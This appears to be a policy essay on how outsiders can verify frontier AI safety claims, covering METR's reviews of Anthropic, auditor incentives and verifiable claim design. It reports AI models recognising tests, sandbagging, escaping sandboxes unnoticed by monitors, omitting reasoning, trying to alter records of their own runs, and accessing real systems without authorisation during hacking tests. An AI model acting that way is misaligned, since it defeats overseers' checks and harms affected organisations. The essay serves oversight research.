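The right to publish is worth less if the evidence must be removed first. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) keeps its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes.

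METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers can judge how much they are taking on trust, though they cannot check the reasoning. In the four-company exercise earlier in the year, METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

An earlier METR review shows why the written terms matter even when a company doesn't use them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did neither, but if it had vetoed the review, outsiders would not have known the review existed.

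Much of this work also reviews the company's own evidence rather than re-testing its claims. For a trial review published in July, SecureBio, which studies biological threats, had Anthropic's unedited risk report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions, according to 春夏冬. That is far more than most regulators get, but it all came from the vendor. Transluce and Apollo plan to run some tests themselves, which is a stronger check.

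### Public laboratories or private auditors?

The US government is relying on private auditors for now. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check against.

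Private assessors have advantages. They can pay competitive salaries, several can work at once, and no minister can order them to keep quiet. METR published two critical assessments of an American developer in autumn 2026, while CAISI's reports were about Chinese models.

Outside assessors such as METR also depend on the companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also discloses that it works from a building that hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have close social ties to them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because many of these relationships would disqualify a financial auditor and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The second point is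 more serious, because an honest assessor with friends at a company can still publish a harsh report, as METR has done, but can't report on systems it is no longer allowed to see.

Paying evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

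#### An experiment with auditors in India

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors. It reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it.

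For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports that a plant met the limit fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

Measuring smoke is simpler than evaluating a language model, and the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But in both cases, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to find the customer's figures correct, and an AI company that hires its own auditor by 31 December will create that incentive.

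Accreditation alone wouldn't remove it. An accredited auditor has shown that it is competent and follows a recognised method, which is useful once such a method exists. Face recognition and medical diagnosis have established measures of error, so accredited laboratories could test those products now. The field has few recognised methods for testing claims that a frontier model is safe. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers how assessors work with a company, but not how they should measure a model.

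The Gujarat results suggest a division of labour that governments could afford. Private auditors would do most of the testing, and a public body would assign them and pay them from a fee on developers. A public laboratory would keep the private test material and repeat some of the auditors' measurements, much as the EPA repeats some of the carmakers' tests. The laboratory would need fewer people than an agency that tested everything itself, but it would still need the power to obtain any model, including one whose developer had just dismissed its auditor.

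## Can safety claims about frontier models be verified in the same way?

In the Gujarat experiment, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and check whether the first had reported honestly. Outsiders can rarely check safety claims this directly for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

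Safety claims are difficult to verify partly because "safe" can mean different things. A developer may mean that its model cannot do something dangerous, that it will not do it, or that safeguards would prevent it.

### Three kinds of safety claim

| Claim | Example | What one bad result shows | What many good results show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | It can't break into a well-defended network unaided | The claim is false | These testers did not get it to succeed |
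| The model will not do it | It doesn't attack systems outside its task | "Never" is false, though "rarely" may be true | It behaves well in situations like the tests |
| Safeguards prevent it | Filters stop it from helping criminals break in | The safeguards can fail | These attackers did not get through in the time they had |

To check a claim about what a model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse, but to check whether safeguards work, they need the product as customers get it, with every filter running. The Zero Energy attacks were run with the safeguards off, so they tested only what a model can do.

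Developers often make two or three of these claims together, which is reasonable if they have evidence for each. But this also lets them switch to another claim when one fails. When testers show that a model can do something dangerous, the company can answer that the model wouldn't do it or that the filters would stop it, and those claims need their own tests.

A safeguard also has to be running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's disclosures. Testers who attack a service where and when its classifiers are working would not detect gaps at other places or times.

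### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, unless the model cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Failures are much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. Their effort to do so is called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts they allow. Suppose officials think a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and their test would reveal the ability, if it is there, with probability *e*. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

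(1 − *e*) ÷ (2 − *e*)

A weak test, with *e* at 30%, lowers the officials' estimate only from 50% to 41%, while a strong one, with *e* at 90%, lowers it to 9%. Repeating the weak test helps little if it fails for the same reason each time, such as a missing tool.

Officials can estimate *e* by trying their methods on a model known to be hiding something. In an auditing game, one team prepares models with a hidden trait and another team tries to find it. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A method's success rate in the game directly measures *e*, but only for the kind of hiding that the first team built in, and a model that had learned to underperform by itself might do it differently.

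Claims about what a model cannot do also become harder to support once it passes the available tests. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. The tests had become too easy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

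METR checked the same kind of claim again that autumn with much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That disagreement matters because a threshold is one of the few parts of a safety claim that outsiders could check, if the company defined it precisely enough.

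### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary re-testing assumes that a product works the same way in a test as in use. This is a safe assumption for face recognition software, which gives the same photographs the same score whoever runs it. A language model, however, can infer that it is being tested from details in its instructions, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy task. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

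Recent models often write about the possibility that they are being evaluated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they were told a monitor was watching.

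The 96% figure does not show that suspicion of being tested improved Mythos 5.2's behavior. A model can consider whether a task is a test without changing what it does. The figure would also be easier to interpret if compared with how often the model considers this during real work.

Even so, the possible error is large. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 96% of tests, testers would see misbehaviour in

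0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

of their runs, one twenty-fifth of the true rate. A larger test would not fix this, since it would only measure the wrong number more precisely. Nor would secret questions, the usual remedy for contaminated benchmarks, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

#### When the model takes reality for a test

Tests can also overstate how harmfully a model would behave in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may do things it would not knowingly do to real ones.

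People disagreed about what such incidents proved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin. One concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals (goals the developer did not intend). The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done if it had known they were real, which is what a "will not" claim is about.

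In AISI's own testing of Mythos 5, by contrast, the internet connection was deliberate. With its hacking safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those nine runs refute any claim that the model never exceeds its task, but 43 runs are too few to establish an exact rate. The rate on that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%, and the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

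Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation. They can also run the same task with and without telling the model that someone is watching. If the results differ, testers have reason not to treat the test result as a forecast. Matching results are weaker evidence, because the model may have suspected a test both times.

### Models that are harder to monitor

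A developer that cannot fully trust its tests can instead monitor the model as it runs. The monitor is commonly a second AI model that reads the first one's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

The institute has tracked this in its pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

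One of those properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can't check how a model solved a problem if the model didn't write its reasoning out.

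Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The finding is only about ability, since AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, testers told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the study, which the institute identified only by a code name.

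The 45% leaves out runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about

0.36 × 45% ≈ 16%

of all runs there. The higher figure is a better guide to the model's ability, and the lower one also reflects its willingness. Neither describes the product that customers use, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

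The developers' own tests also showed declines in monitorability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs, but their reasoning about it remained visible, and METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

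AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But the absence of alarms now proves less than it did. If monitors raise no alarm in *n* independent uses and would catch a share *d* of serious incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the incident rate of about

3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

After a million uses without an alarm, the upper limit on the incident rate is 1 in 300,000 if the monitors catch 90% of incidents, but 1 in 100,000 if they catch 30%. Developers seldom know this detection rate, *d*, well. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limitations are poorly understood.

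### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, which is not a public body, has done the most informative outside check of a broad safety claim so far. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic had previously rated that risk "very low".

Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's assessment of the claim in October. Their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight", relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and involved no re-testing.

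Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples the company withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

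METR's agreement with Anthropic rests mostly on what the models could not do, and much less on what they would not do or what safeguards would prevent. That support will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards and alignment methods stay as good as they were in July. METR would need to repeat the exercise for each substantially stronger model, and at some point the limits on capability will no longer be enough to support the same conclusion.

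### What carries over from product testing

Several practices from ordinary re-testing work just as well for safety claims. Testers should name the exact version they tested and publish their settings, including how they counted refusals, since that choice alone changes the sandbox result for Mythos 5.2 from 45% to roughly 16%.

Reproducing the developer's own safety test is still a sensible first step, but it can't expose a model that did well because it recognised the test, since the model would probably recognise it again. Private tests help with another problem Cotra raises, which is that training may simply have taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

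Safety testers also need things that product testers rarely need, such as a version of the model with its safeguards off to test alongside the released one.

#### Internal records

Developers hold records of what their models have done in tests and in the company's own work. These records can reveal rare behaviour that no staged test would produce. METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

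Anthropic's investigation of the four hacking incidents shows how easily a search of such records can miss something. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Preparing for an outside check helped it find the fourth. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the first scan had missed, and the fourth incident was in that set.

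Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to rule out a method that catches only 47% of such incidents, which would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 5%). The known incidents may also have been easier to find because the company already knew their features.

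Records can be ambiguous even when nobody has overlooked them. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

#### Checks after release

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, published by AISI in May 2026) divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents. Assessors already rely on the later stages. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's main worry was that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the tests, and it also noticed some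 minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

One of the four hacking incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it until August. The incident occurred in a test, so it does not contradict METR's point about public use. It does show that a few weeks without a known incident can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody has looked in the right place. An agency should find out how the developer looked for incidents before it takes any reassurance from not hearing of one.

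### Can testing ever support a safety claim?

Some critics would reject any attempt to verify safety by testing, because tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but can never establish that it is safe. If models carry out a billion tasks a year and a single catastrophe is too many, the rate of catastrophic behaviour must be well below one in a billion. Even three billion independent tests without a catastrophe would show only that the rate was below one in a billion, and nobody can run that many realistic tests. The models may also recognise the tests. Results for one version may not hold for the next, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

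The trend partly supports the critics. The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, said that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct", according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*.

The critics are right that no agency should accept a high test score on its own as proof that a catastrophe won't happen. But testing is still useful, because officials have to decide something about each model, and a test that could have revealed a danger and didn't is better than no test. The better answers to the critics change what the tests have to prove.

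#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a step in this direction. Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR.

The August 2026 report goes further, with eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, which is a "cannot" claim. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Other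 claims concern whether the company's protections would limit the harm.

This structure lets an outsider challenge one claim at a time and shows how much the conclusion would weaken if that claim failed. METR did something similar in its review when it accepted the argument from limited capability but rejected the evidence against misalignment, a distinction that a single overall score wouldn't have allowed.

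A safety case can still look stronger than it is if its parts share a weakness. Suppose a catastrophe requires the model to be capable of it, inclined to do it and able to get past the safeguards, and the developer puts each at 10%. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model has recognised the tests and misled the developer on every point. The total rises more than 20-fold, to about 2.1%, almost all of it from the shared cause. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on anything that could undermine several claims together. Anthropic does list, as a limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

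Another weakness is that Anthropic rates various outcomes in vague terms, as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Readers could assign quite different probabilities to those phrases, and it's hard to imagine a test result that would refute "somewhat unlikely".

#### Limits on use

A developer can also make a weaker safety claim. If an AI agent has no internet access, nobody has to show that it would behave well online. If an engineer checks the agent's work before anyone uses it, a mistake does less harm.

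Such limits can make it feasible to gather enough evidence. If a model completes 3,000 realistic, independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. That result is far too weak to justify a million unsupervised tasks, which could still include up to 1,000 failures. It may be enough for 20 supervised tasks, where the chance of any failure would be at most about 2%.

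Limiting what an agent can reach makes it less useful, and customers will press for more access. The limits are also safety claims of the third kind, and somebody has to test them. The Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents, for example, were supposed to have no internet access. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce limits at all once people have downloaded the model.

### What a checkable claim would have to state

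Texas made Pieces Technologies explain what its hallucination rate meant or have an auditor substantiate it. Doing the same for safety claims about frontier models would help. The table uses invented figures to show how a developer could rewrite a claim that its coding agent stays within its task.

| Part of the claim | Hard to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our latest model" | A named version, with its tools and safeguards listed |
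| Behaviour | "Respects boundaries" | Does not use a login or reach a computer that the task did not authorise |
| Conditions | "In normal use" | Coding tasks of up to eight hours, without internet access |
| Rate | "Rarely" | Fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | "Extensive testing" | The number of tests, every failure, and how often the model mentioned being tested |
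| Expiry | None | Six months, or the next update if that comes first |
| Response to failure | None | The company suspends the agent until it has found the cause |

An agency could check the rate by running about 3,000 tasks of its own. It would also need to know how the developer searched its records of real use, because a clean test result would not be enough for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

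Other kinds of claim need a measure of effort instead of a rate. A developer that says its model can't carry out some attack should state which tools it used, how much computing and how many expert hours it spent trying to make the model succeed, and whether the same methods had uncovered an ability that someone had deliberately hidden. A developer that makes a claim about safeguards should state how skilled the attackers were, how long they had, and who chose the forbidden requests. An agency could try to beat a specific result such as "ten specialists failed to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours", which it couldn't do with a general claim of "robust safeguards".

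Developers are most likely to resist the last row of the table. In a list of criticisms reproduced by Mowshowitz, Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company can keep that flexibility and still publish precise claims, but if a claim then failed a re-test, a regulator without powers of its own could do little except publish the result.
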